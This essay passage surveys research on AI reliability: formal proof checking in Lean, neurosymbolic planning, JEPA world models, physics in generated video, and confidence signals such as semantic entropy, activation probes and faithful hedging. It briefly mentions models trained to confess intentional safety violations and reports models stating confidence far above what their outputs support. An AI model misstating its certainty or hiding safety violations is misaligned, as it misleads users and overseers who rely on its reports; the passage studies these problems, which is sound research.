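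Real mismatches between a formal statement and the intended problem are subtler. Alexeev and Mixon's *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof* (2025) addresses an Erdős problem about sets of integers modulo v. An existing Lean version accidentally allowed v = 0, where congruence is just equality, so that case has little to do with the question Erdős asked. ChatGPT wrote all of Alexeev and Mixon's Lean proof, but they checked the statement themselves. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that Aristotle's first proof resolved one version of the problem, but nobody was sure it was the intended one. A second run settled the matter two days later.

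*Formal Conjectures* reports an audit of the 100 statements in the table above, which found 14 that did not faithfully express their source. Seven of these had shifted slightly in meaning but were no easier, four could not be proved as written, and three were weaker than intended, so a proof of one could be wrongly counted as a success. The statements came from a project with expert review, and the paper describes 14% as a lower bound. Across the whole collection, contributors have fixed 291 such errors. They find some by running automated provers on open conjectures, since a surprise proof or disproof usually exposes a badly written statement.

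*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) proposes a more systematic test. A program lists things that should follow from the English statement and things that should not, translates them into Lean, and checks whether the formal statement implies them. The paper reports that this test caught 89.6% of altered statements, with a false-alarm rate of 3.0%, while a language model acting as judge caught 63.3%. These figures need replication. The paper defines its target as errors that survive Lean's type-checking, yet reports that type-checking alone caught 41.2% of them. The test statements are also translated by machine, and the translator could make the same mistake in both the formal statement and the tests.

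This gap may be impossible to close completely, because one side of the comparison is in English. *Position* (2026) argues that a guarantee holds only when a sound symbolic checker makes the final decision, and that using a learned judge reintroduces the chance of wrongly accepting an output. That is right about proofs, but the translation from English still depends on a person or a learned model.

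### Joining a generator to explicit rules

Lean suits mathematics, but only statements whose definitions someone has formalised. Neurosymbolic systems apply the same idea more widely by joining a neural network to explicit symbols, such as logical rules or a knowledge graph. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entities, such as "Tarnbury footbridge, opened, 1893".

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for such hybrids for decades. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) observe that a neural network may produce an output that breaks a known constraint, needs a lot of data to learn what an expert could state in a line, and does worse when conditions differ from those in training. An explicit rule applies even to cases that nobody has seen. Their simplest example is the distance from Chicago to Tokyo, which ChatGPT could get wrong on its own but could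 look up by translating the question into a query for Wolfram Alpha, a computational knowledge engine.

A robot experiment at Tufts University shows the advantage Marcus has in mind. Duggan, Lorang and colleagues compared a hybrid with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions directly into robot movements. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of pieces one at a time without placing a larger piece on a smaller one. Marcus reports in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that the hybrid solved the three-block version 95% of the time, against 34% for the best vision-language-action model. On a four-block version that none of the systems had seen, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the others never finished. It also used close to a hundredth of the energy. However, the puzzle favors the hybrid because it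 consists almost entirely of rules, and Marcus points out that the system was built for this purpose.

*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) combines a vision-language model with a formal checker. The model explores a scene and records its state, such as which object is on which shelf. A separate file defines each action's preconditions and effects in PDDL, a standard planning language. As the model generates a plan, a program allows only actions whose preconditions hold, updates the state after each one, and searches over the alternatives. Open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters used this way substantially outperformed larger models that chose actions directly. The plan is guaranteed to follow the rules in the file, but it may fail in the real room if the model records the state incorrectly, for example by listing a cup on the wrong shelf.

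A system can learn some rules from examples, so people don't have to write them all by hand. *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (2025) describes a system that learned the rules of the Tower of Hanoi from a handful of demonstrations, while purely neural baselines failed even with 500.

Text is harder to check because the rules have to be applied to ordinary language. ARC, by Bayless and colleagues, uses a language model to translate a company's written policies into logic, then translates each statement a chatbot makes and tests it against them. If the policy allows refunds for 30 days, the check should stop the chatbot from promising to refund a purchase made 40 days ago. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) reports the developers' figure of over 99% soundness, meaning that ARC almost never approves an invalid statement. The figure doesn't measure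 how many valid statements ARC rejects. *VERAFI* (2025) identifies Amazon Bedrock's Automated Reasoning checks as a commercial use of the approach. ARC has the same translation problem as Lean, both for the policy and for the chatbot's statement.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes a report-writing system that gives firm guarantees about its input data but not about its free text, which it checks for unsupported claims using a partly neural method that trades accuracy against speed.

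The usual reply to Marcus is that general models with tools already do all this. It is a good reply, but it also concedes part of his argument, because Belle and Marcus count code interpreters inside chatbots as neurosymbolic. On that definition, the two sides are describing the same systems, though Belle and Marcus leave open in a footnote whether a Python interpreter counts in quite the same way as a logic solver. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, a 2026 interview, Marcus argues that AI companies have quietly adopted symbolic methods, for instance in Claude Code.

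They still disagree about how much structure people should build in. Scientific American reports that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks adding a hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake". The Lean results partly support each side. Without tools, Claude Opus 5 proved 38.6% of the statements in *Formal Conjectures*, compared with 48.7% for AlphaProof, a specialised Google DeepMind prover that Belle and Marcus present as a success for their approach. With Lean to check its drafts, Opus 5 reached 68.0%, slightly above the 66.0% of a newer DeepMind system that combines AlphaProof with a general model. These systems differ in size and computing budget, so the ranking is rough, but the symbolic checker seems to matter a great deal and a purpose-built neural partner for it much less. Testing whether this holds for robots would require giving a general model a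 planner to call, which the Tufts figures don't cover.

### Predicting states instead of pixels

A rule file works for puzzles and refund policies, but nobody can write rules for everything that happens when a hand pushes a cup. A world model instead learns from data, usually video and records of a robot's actions, to predict how a situation will change.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks this is where research should go. He told an audience in April 2026 that large language models are not the future of AI and that they "fool us into thinking they are smart" because they handle language, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He doesn't want models to predict pixels either. The usual reason, given in *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026), is that a model that has to redraw the whole scene uses capacity on flickering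 light and shifting backgrounds, which don't affect what a robot should do.

His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder E turns an observation o into an embedding that describes the state of the scene. A predictor P takes that embedding and an encoded action g(a), and predicts the embedding of the next observation. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) trains all three parts by minimising the average of

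‖P(E(oₖ), g(aₖ)) − E(oₖ₊₁)‖² + λR(E)

The first term is the squared distance between the predicted embedding and the real one. If this were the only term, an encoder could make prediction perfect by giving every scene the same embedding, which would be useless. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises that collapse.

To plan, the program encodes a picture of the goal, runs many action sequences through the predictor, and picks the one whose final embedding is closest to the goal's. In model predictive control, the robot carries out only the start of the plan, looks again, and replans, so it can use a real observation to correct a bad prediction before the error grows.

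Meta's V-JEPA 2 has controlled real robot arms in this way on tasks it had not been trained for. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that the model takes about 16 seconds to plan each action, while a comparable planner that generates pixels takes about four minutes. Even 16 seconds is slow for a robot. In a comparison, *UniJEPA* (2026) reports a planning success rate of 68.9% for *LeWorldModel* (2026), a smaller model that trains its encoder and predictor together from raw pixels.

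*GURU* (2026) describes recent proofs that a JEPA with a suitable penalty recovers the true underlying variables of a system if the system's laws stay fixed over time and random disturbances simply add to its state. Real scenes often violate both conditions. The design in *GURU*, which is meant for spacecraft and reactors, therefore adds symbolic checks and does not act in situations unlike the training data.

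Another limitation of grounding a chatbot in a JEPA is that a JEPA outputs embeddings, which people cannot read. Something else has to turn its predictions into an answer, and that step could go wrong as easily as any other generation.

LeCun's critics object that large generators learn world models anyway. Features found inside language models give this some support, as does recent robotics. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) lists several robot controllers that developers made by adapting pretrained video generators, which suggests that such generators had learned something about how scenes change. Its own experiments test whether a JEPA's embeddings can support robot control without a full generator. Both approaches evidently work, and the argument that JEPA is more efficient is stronger than the argument that generators can't learn physics. But accurate prediction doesn't prove that either kind of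 model has learned the underlying physics. The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits predicted positions well without learning Newton's law.

### Physics in generated video

If video generators do learn how the world works, their videos should show it. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) tests this with separate questions about whether each video has the right objects, whether they perform the right actions, and whether they behave as physics requires. A vision-language model or a person answers the questions, and scores run from 0 to 1. OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 0.95 on objects, 0.75 on actions and 0.69 on physics. Google's Veo 3 scored 0.98, 0.78 and 0.68. Both did far better than the two open models in the comparison.

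These generators almost always draw the objects the user asked for, but much less often make them move in a physically correct way. The difference between Sora 2 and Veo 3 on physics is well within the reported spread, so the test doesn't show which is better. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

A learned judge can miss the same errors that a generator makes, so human checks matter. *PhyMetric* (2026) ran three vision-language judges with and without a written description of the expected physics, and compared their judgments with those of 50 people who saw only the video and its caption. *PhyDetEx* (2025) instead trained a detector for implausible physics. The detector also ranked Sora 2 above the other generators tested. *PhyDetEx* then used it to pick good and bad examples for further training. That may make a generator's videos more plausible, but the finished generator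 still produces each video without a physical check.

### Image generators that look things up

An ordinary image generator asked for a picture of the Tarnbury footbridge would draw some iron footbridge. Several research systems from 2025 and 2026 search for the real subject before drawing it. *Gen-Searcher* (2026) searches both text and images, selects up to five references, and writes a prompt that ties each visual detail to one of them. *ToolArtist* (2026) also instructs its model to review each image and, if the image is unsatisfactory, to change the prompt or swap the references and draw again.

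The search for reference images can fail much as retrieval does in RAG. The selection prompt in *World-To-Image* (2025) requires the model to choose at least one reference, even if every candidate shows the wrong subject, such as a different bridge. *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (2026) scores the references separately from the generated image. A judge compares the references with a correct picture of the target and fails them if they show another edition, model year or person.

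Developers make more modest claims for the finished images than the designs might suggest. *GenAgent* (2026), in which a multimodal model uses an image generator as a tool, scored 0.69 or 0.72 on a test of world knowledge, depending on the generator. GPT-4o scored 0.80, and an open model that reasons before drawing scored 0.70. GenAgent's developers ran this comparison themselves, whereas outside evaluators tested Sora 2 and Veo 3.

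## Can a model tell which of its answers are wrong?

No proof checker covers the history of footbridges, and a search may miss the county record. A model that answers anyway has only its own confidence to go on, so a great deal depends on whether that confidence runs lower for its wrong answers. Researchers measure it in five main ways, which differ in cost and in how much access to the model they need:

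| Signal | What it measures | Extra work per answer | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | How likely the model found the tokens it wrote | None | Output probabilities |
| Stated confidence | A number or phrase that the model writes about its answer | A few more tokens | Text only |
| P(True) | The probability of "True" when a program shows the model its own answer | One short query, plus any extra samples | Output probabilities |
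| Semantic entropy | How much the meaning varies when the model answers repeatedly | About ten more answers, and comparisons between them | Text only, in the simplest version |
| Activation probe | A small classifier's reading of the network's internal state | Almost none, after training on labelled answers | Internal activations |

### Asking the model

Token probability reflects uncertainty about wording as well as about the answer itself. Multiple-choice questions remove most of the uncertainty about wording because the answer is a single letter. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) used them to test a series of Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. When the prompt listed the options with letters, the larger models were well calibrated. Replacing one option with "none of the above" reduced accuracy and calibration. Post-training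 also seemed to worsen calibration, though dividing all the logits by 2.5 before the softmax largely corrected this.

Most real questions aren't multiple choice, so Kadavath and colleagues also had the models judge their own answers. A program samples an answer, shows it to the same model with the choices "(A) True" and "(B) False", and takes the probability of "(A)" as the score, P(True). Without worked examples in the prompt, scores were typically close to 50%. A few examples improved calibration. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers also helped with short questions, but less with code and mathematics. The models were worse at judging their own answers than those of smaller models, perhaps because a model's own errors are answers it already rates as plausible.

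A variant called P(IK), for "I know", predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer each trivia question 30 times and trained it to predict the share of right answers. The AUROC was 0.864 on new trivia questions, but on tasks outside its training it was 0.624 for school mathematics and 0.606 for completing stories. Training on more kinds of task, still excluding mathematics, raised the AUROC for mathematics to 0.752. P(IK) can also rise when the prompt includes a relevant document. For an obscure question about a rodeo hall of fame, it went from 18% to 78% when the relevant Wikipedia article was added.

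These models are four years old, and many companies now sell access to a model without revealing its probabilities. Users can still ask the model to state its confidence, but that number is generated text and need not match the model's token probabilities. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on medical questions with the correct option removed. Llama 3 8B stated an average confidence of 97%, while its token probabilities for the answer letters it chose averaged 28%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 86% and 88%.

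Confidence may not be the best thing to ask a model to rate. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, complete 38 kinds of task and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on seven scales, including confidence, effort, ability, understanding and pleasantness. Self-rated effort was most often the best predictor of failure. On the harder tasks, using each model's best scale instead of confidence raised AUROC by an average of 6.7 points for proprietary models and 8.9 for open ones.

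Those gains are probably somewhat overstated, because they come from picking the best of seven scales after seeing the results. The tasks also ranged from word puzzles to research-level science, so a model could score well by rating the hard kinds of task as high-effort, even if its ratings did not distinguish right from wrong answers within each kind.

### Semantic entropy

Another approach ignores what the model claims and looks at whether it keeps giving the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured this by comparing meanings instead of sentences. Suppose we want to know who designed the Tarnbury footbridge:

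1. Sample. The model answers the question ten times, with a different random seed each time.
2. Cluster. A language model compares the answers and puts two in the same cluster if each implies the other, given the question. "Hallam designed it" and "The designer was Hallam" go together. Say that seven answers name Hallam, two name Pryce and one names Oakes.
3. Compute the entropy. If P(c) is the share of answers in cluster c, then

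SE = −Σ_c P(c) ln P(c) = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Ten answers with one meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give ln 10, or about 2.30. If all ten sentences were worded differently, an entropy over exact sentences would also be 2.30, even though seven of them mean the same thing. For the opening date, where the model's answers varied much more, ten answers might split into clusters of 3, 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which gives 1.64 nats. A system can then flag or withhold any answer whose entropy is above a cut-off.

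This version needs only the text of the answers. The standard version weights each answer by its probability, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two performed about equally well. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for the entropy of the token sequences, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's final hidden state. The models tested, Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, are now old. Semantic entropy did about equally well at every size from 7 to 70 billion parameters, whereas P(True) seemed to do better with larger models.

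Clustering sometimes goes wrong. In one test, the model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1998 and other times as 1 October 1998. The program treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer. Longer texts take more work to check, because a program has to split them into claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and sample new answers to every question.

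The method also has a more basic limitation: it detects only errors that vary. If Hallam was the designer but the model names Pryce all ten times, the entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues accept this and claim to detect only "confabulations", their term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) calls recurring wrong answers "ghosts" and scattered ones "flickering", and calculates a separate detection score for each. Separate scores are sensible because a good average could come entirely from the flickering errors.

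Sampling ten answers to deliver one also takes a lot of computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates semantic entropy with a Bayesian method that needed 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a simple classifier to predict from the model's activations whether the entropy would be high. Once trained, the classifier needs no repeated sampling, and it can predict this before the model has written anything.

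### Reading the activations

Most probes aim at correctness itself. Researchers collect answers, label them right or wrong, and record the vector h of internal activations behind each one. A linear probe then learns a weight vector w and a constant b such that

p = σ(w·h + b)

is high for wrong answers, where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probe adds almost nothing to the running cost, because the model has to compute h anyway.

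In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested detectors that score every token as a model writes, so a false name or date can be flagged before the sentence ends. They had models write long, detailed answers, then used Claude Sonnet 4 with web search to mark each person, place, date or citation as supported or not. On Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe distinguished false entities from supported ones with an AUROC of 0.87. Adding small trainable components to the model's layers raised the AUROC to 0.90. A version of semantic entropy adapted to long text reached 0.71.

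The labels were costly and imperfect. When Obeso and colleagues planted known errors in Wikipedia passages, their labelling system caught 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The system also labelled an entity false if its search found too little information to decide, so a probe could be marked correct for flagging a fact that was true but obscure.

*MultiHaluDet* (2026) reports even higher figures, with AUROCs above 0.98 on trivia questions, but the wrong answers were synthetic. A planted falsehood may be much easier to detect than an error the model generated itself. On the same benchmarks, simpler scores based on token probability did no better than chance, which also suggests that the test was unusual. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports 0.879 to 0.894 for a probe that reads a second model's activations while that model processes the answer. However, the probe checks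 whether the answer agrees with a supplied text, so the evidence is already available.

A probe may also predict errors by recognising hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this on models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. Hidden states from early in the reasoning added little to predictions across different questions after accounting for question difficulty. They could still help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty cannot explain. This leaves open whether such a signal means the model is reading its own state.

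### What it costs to remove the errors

Most of the published AUROC values that Yona and colleagues reviewed for factual questions lie between 0.70 and 0.85. They argue that even 0.8, though far better than chance, is far from good enough. They believe that models have become more accurate mainly by storing more facts, and have improved much less at separating the questions they can answer correctly from those they can't.

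Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. They drew confidence scores for the right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, modelled on published results, and adjusted the scores until calibration was nearly perfect. The AUROC was 0.71. The simulated model declined to answer whenever its confidence fell below a cut-off. Raising the cut-off until the error rate dropped from 25% to 5% also discarded 52% of the right answers, a loss they call the "utility tax".

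The error rate in their appendix is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. Out of 100 questions, the model starts with 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones, and ends up with 36 right, 5 wrong and 59 unanswered. Of the 41 answers it gives, 5 are wrong, or about one in eight, while a user who hears "5% errors" might expect one in 20.

To reduce wrong answers to one in 20 of those it gives, the model would have to discard far more of its right answers. With the same two distributions, it would discard about 97% of them, keeping roughly two of the 75. This result depends heavily on the shape of the simulated scores at the very top of the range, so it doesn't predict how a real model would perform.

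Yona and colleagues also give the tax for better signals, again for a cut from 25% to 5% of all questions:

| AUROC | Right answers lost | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% | 36 | 5 | 59 |
| 0.85 | about 28% | 54 | 5 | 41 |
| 0.95 or more | under 5% | over 71 | 5 | under 24 |

They recommend that researchers publish the whole utility–error curve, which plots the share of questions answered correctly against the share answered wrongly at every confidence cut-off. A company can halve its model's errors by making the model decline more often, but this only moves it along the same curve. A real improvement gives more right answers at the same error rate. When they plotted results from SimpleQA Verified, the test of hard short facts, most frontier models rarely declined and made many errors. The more cautious models answered fewer questions correctly,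 and no model came close to answering everything correctly without errors.

The simulation calculates what an AUROC of 0.71 would imply and does not measure any particular model. The values behind it are also dated. Besides Farquhar and colleagues' average of 0.79, the review cites AUROCs of 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions and 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o mini on biographies. Newer frontier models may well be better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. P(True) improves with model size, which gives some reason to expect this.

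### Is the signal missing or only hard to read?

Yona and colleagues suspect that the network often lacks the information needed to separate true from false. They point out that truth probes tend to work badly on subjects outside their training, and that models make some errors with high internal confidence. They also cite Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), who trained models to "confess" to intentional safety violations and found that this ability did not carry over to hallucinations. In their view, a model can't confess to an error it has no internal record of. Alternatively, the model may have a record that the training didn't teach it to report.

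Others think models do represent truth and researchers need better probes to find it. Obeso and colleagues provide good evidence for this. On the same Llama model, a linear probe achieved an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for sampled answers, so sampling had clearly missed a lot of information that the probe could use. Their probes, trained only on false entities, also helped detect wrong answers to mathematics problems, which is evidence that such probes can generalise.

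*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) adds evidence that many errors don't come from missing facts. It asks models to choose between two scientists, then tests them separately on the facts that decide the choice. One version of Claude got both factual questions right 76% of the time but chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases, which made up 61% of its errors. A complete lack of the deciding facts explained at most 5.5% of errors. When a model chooses wrongly despite getting the facts right, the network already contains the information needed to catch the error, though it may take another question to bring it out.

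That can't be true of every mistake. If most of the training text gives the wrong designer for the footbridge, the model may store that name the same way it stores a true one, and then no probe could tell the two apart. I expect better probes to lower the utility tax for a good share of errors but leave some "ghosts" untouched. An AUROC of 0.90 would still leave a sizeable tax in the simulation, and the 0.90 from Obeso and colleagues is based on noisy labels.

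### Wording doubt instead of hiding it

Yona and colleagues propose avoiding the tax by having the model give its doubtful answers but word them as doubtful. They redefine a hallucination as a confident error, meaning false information given without suitable qualification. A wrong answer that begins with "possibly" no longer counts as a hallucination, so part of the improvement comes from the new definition.

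Their actual target, faithful uncertainty, is stricter than more hedging. For an assertion A, they define

conf(A) = 1 − (the share of repeated answers that contradict A)

dec(A) = the probability a reader would give A, judging only by the wording

faithfulness = 1 − the average of |dec(A) − conf(A)| over the assertions in a response

Three of the ten answers about the footbridge contradict "Hallam", so confidence (conf) is 0.7. If the model writes "Hallam designed it" and a reader takes that as 95% certain, faithfulness is 0.75. If it writes "It was probably Hallam" and the reader takes that as 70% certain, faithfulness is 1.

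The attraction is that a model doesn't need to know the truth to meet this target. It only has to match its words to its own consistency, which a program can measure. It also keeps the right answers that abstaining would throw away. (In a system with tools, the same confidence could decide when to search.)

Discrimination still matters, because a faithful "probably" is informative about the bridge only if the model is more consistent when it is right. But the reader now picks the cut-off, and can act on a 60% answer about a quiz while ignoring one about a drug dose. Faithful wording also can't flag the error when a model wrongly names Pryce ten times out of ten. Yona and colleagues call such errors honest mistakes and think only more knowledge can fix them.

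### Training a model to judge its own confidence

Current models do poorly at matching their wording to their confidence. The usual measure of this faithfulness, cMFG, gives equal weight to all confidence levels, so a model can't score well just by sounding certain about everything. A model gets 0.5 if its wording is unrelated to its confidence, and leading models typically get 0.5 to 0.7.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained small models to do better. Yona is also one of the authors. Reinforcement learning has a model try several answers and shifts its weights towards those that earn more reward than the group's average. Their method, RLMF, adds a reward for self-judgement:

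1. The model writes several responses to a question, with a confidence score for each sentence.
2. A program estimates from repeated samples how consistently the model makes each claim. F_gold is the share of sentences whose stated score is close to that estimate.
3. The model predicts this share itself, which gives F_pred.
4. The program computes Z = 1 − (F_pred − F_gold)², which is 1 for a perfect prediction.
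5. If a response is more faithful than the group's average, the program multiplies the faithfulness part of its learning signal by 1 + Z.

For example, if 80% of a response's scores are faithful, the multiplier is 2 when the model predicts 80% and 1.75 when it predicts 30%. Separate rewards for right answers and for calibration against the facts are meant to stop the model from becoming faithful but useless.

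Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 questions from PopQA, the set about obscure subjects. Half were the questions on which the model rated its own hedging as most faithful, and half were those on which it rated it least faithful. They then tested on ten datasets, using a refined version of cMFG:

| Model | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 31% |
| with ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% |
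| with RLMF | 0.84 | 41% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 55% |
| with ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% |
| with RLMF | 0.83 | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted to hedge faithfully | 0.70 | 78% |
| GPT-5, prompted to hedge faithfully | 0.61 | 69% |

The scores held up on subjects far from the training questions, including mathematics. In a second stage, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rewrites the numbers as ordinary hedges, which left the scores almost unchanged at 0.82 and 0.83.

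The paper's gain of "up to 63%" over ordinary reinforcement learning comes from Qwen, which ordinary training made worse. On Llama, the gain was about 9%, but ordinary training made the model's consistency a better guide to whether its answers were correct, with a Brier score of 0.20 against 0.26 (lower is better). The largest model trained had 8 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the method would help a frontier model as much.

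The table also shows that faithfulness is a poor guide to accuracy. After RLMF, Llama describes its own consistency better than GPT-5 does, yet it gets 59% of the questions wrong. GPT-5 is the better choice for a user who wants correct answers, but the choice may be harder for someone who wants to know which answers to check. It is also unclear whether the trained model reads its own state or has learned which kinds of question tend to produce inconsistent answers.

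### When "insufficient information" is on the list

Abstaining should be easiest when a question offers it as an option. Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested this with 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and recorded how often each model chose it. They also counted wrong answers given with a stated confidence above 80%:

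| Model | Released | Chose "insufficient information" | Confident wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 36.8% | 42.4% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 2024 | 23.8% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 19.2% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 15.6% | 82.8% |

All five models abstained less than 40% of the time. The Llama row is unreliable because the paper's abstention and error rates for it don't add up to 100%. The models are all at least a year old, and only GPT-5 was released after 2024.

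Tahermazandarani and colleagues removed the right option and left the clinical facts in place, though they present this as a test of missing clinical information. "Insufficient information" is an odd answer for a model that can identify the right treatment but doesn't find it listed. "None of the above" would have fitted better, although Anthropic's models also had trouble with that option in 2022. The result is better evidence that models tend to pick from whatever list they are given than that they miss gaps in a patient's history.

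In a second experiment, warnings that details might be missing barely changed the models' confidence. This was arguably correct, since the questions were complete.

GPT-5's results show why confidence and abstention need separate measurements. It abstained half as often as GPT-4o but gave less than half as many confident wrong answers. Its average stated confidence fell from 81% on the normal questions to 69% when the right option was removed, while GPT-4o's fell from 91% to 86%. GPT-5's confidence was therefore some indication that something was wrong, but the model still picked a wrong treatment or diagnosis in four cases out of five. Exam-style scoring, which gives no credit for declining to answer, may have trained it to pick one anyway.

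## Do models read their own internal states, or only imitate doing so?

Suppose a model answers confidently about the Golden Gate Bridge but writes "I'm not certain" when asked who designed the Tarnbury footbridge. The hedge may reflect the model's internal state, such as probability spread over several names. It may also be a habit learned from people, who hedge more when they write about obscure structures. A model with this habit would hedge whenever a question contains a rare name, even if it knew the designer. Testing whether hedges predict wrong answers can't separate the two explanations. Models usually do know less about obscure bridges, so the habit alone gives an AUROC above 0.5.

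The third sense of awareness requires the internal state to cause the report. Binder and colleagues set a related condition, that introspection must produce knowledge that originates in internal states and that outside observers can't access. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses this condition as its definition of introspection. A habit of hedging on rare names doesn't meet it, since anyone who reads the question can see that the name is rare.

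### Predicting oneself and predicting others

Binder's condition suggests a test called cross-prediction. Experimenters record how model A behaves on many questions and train A to predict that behaviour. They train a second model, B, on the same record, then have both models predict A's behaviour on new questions. If A relies only on patterns in the questions, B can learn those patterns too and should do equally well. If A predicts 70% of its own answers and B predicts 60%, the ten-point gap may reflect something that only A can access. B needs to be at least as capable as A, or the gap could mean that B is a weaker learner.

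Even a clean gap between how well A and B predict A's answers doesn't show how A makes its predictions. A might just work out the answer, as a person would if asked "What would you say if I asked you 7 × 8?" B can't run A's computation, so A would have an advantage even without monitoring its own internal states.

The published results conflict. The survey by Liu and colleagues cites Binder and colleagues' work as evidence that models have some access to their own knowledge, though Binder and colleagues also found that models struggle to predict difficulty on hard or unfamiliar tasks. Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether models introspect about their knowledge of language and concluded that they do not. Both findings could be right, since a model might be able to predict its answer to a question but not report what it knows about grammar.

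### Two signals behind trained confidence

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, looked at what a model learns from its own record. They used 10 small open-weight models and five sets of multiple-choice questions: science and arithmetic with 4 or 10 options each, and medicine with 4. For each question, they defined accuracy as the probability the model gives the right option. They also measured output consistency, which is high when the model strongly favours one option, right or wrong:

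consistency = 1 − H(p) / log M

H(p) is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options, and M is the number of options. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.97 to 1887, the wrong year for the footbridge, and 0.01 to each of three other years, one of which is right. Its accuracy is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88.

Yax and colleagues trained each model, with a linear probe on its final activations, to predict its accuracy before answering, then tested it on topics left out of the training. The correlation with accuracy was 0.04 for the confidence that models stated in words before training and 0.73 for the trained probe. Part of that difference may come from using a probe instead of the model's stated confidence.

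The probe was trained to predict accuracy, but its confidence often tracked consistency instead. On medical questions with Qwen3.5-9B, the probe's confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It greatly overestimated accuracy on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. But models trained on arithmetic tracked consistency again when tested on science or medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the closer the confidence came to consistency rather than accuracy.

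Yax and colleagues call consistency tracking "first-person" metacognition, because the model reads how concentrated its own beliefs are. They call accuracy tracking "third-person", because the model learns its track record on familiar topics, as an outside observer could. Consistency tracking appeared early in training and carried over to new subjects. The probe still detected it when they moved the probe to the middle of the network. Because the network computes answer probabilities at the end, the probe wasn't just copying them.

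The "first-person" label is plausible but goes a little beyond the evidence. Another model might also learn which questions a model tends to answer inconsistently, and training one model to predict another's consistency would test this. The training also leaves the modified network unable to answer questions, so a specialised copy of the model reads the state, rather than a chatbot describing itself. It is more certain that, in an unfamiliar subject, this kind of training is unlikely to expose errors that the model makes consistently.

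### Giving the model something to gain

A model can also show what it knows about itself by acting on it. Ackerman (2025) built two games to test this, the Delegate Game and the Second Chance Game, drawing on research into metacognition in animals, which can't report their confidence in words. Suppose a model earns a point for each right answer and can pass any question to a partner who is right 60% of the time. It gains by passing the questions it has less than a 60% chance of answering correctly, an advantage it would not get by choosing questions at random.

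According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, Ackerman found that models can sometimes anticipate their answers and use that information. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) describes the evidence as limited and dependent on context. Humble-sounding text doesn't help a model win a game, but the model could still win by passing on questions that look hard. The experimenter therefore has to compare the model's choices with those that the questions' visible difficulty would predict.

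Cacioli's battery offers a similar choice after the model has answered. It has 524 questions in six areas, from learning invented words to comparing numbers. In five of them, the model answers, then chooses whether to keep or withdraw the answer and whether to bet on it. The main score is

withdraw delta = P(withdraw | wrong) − P(withdraw | right)

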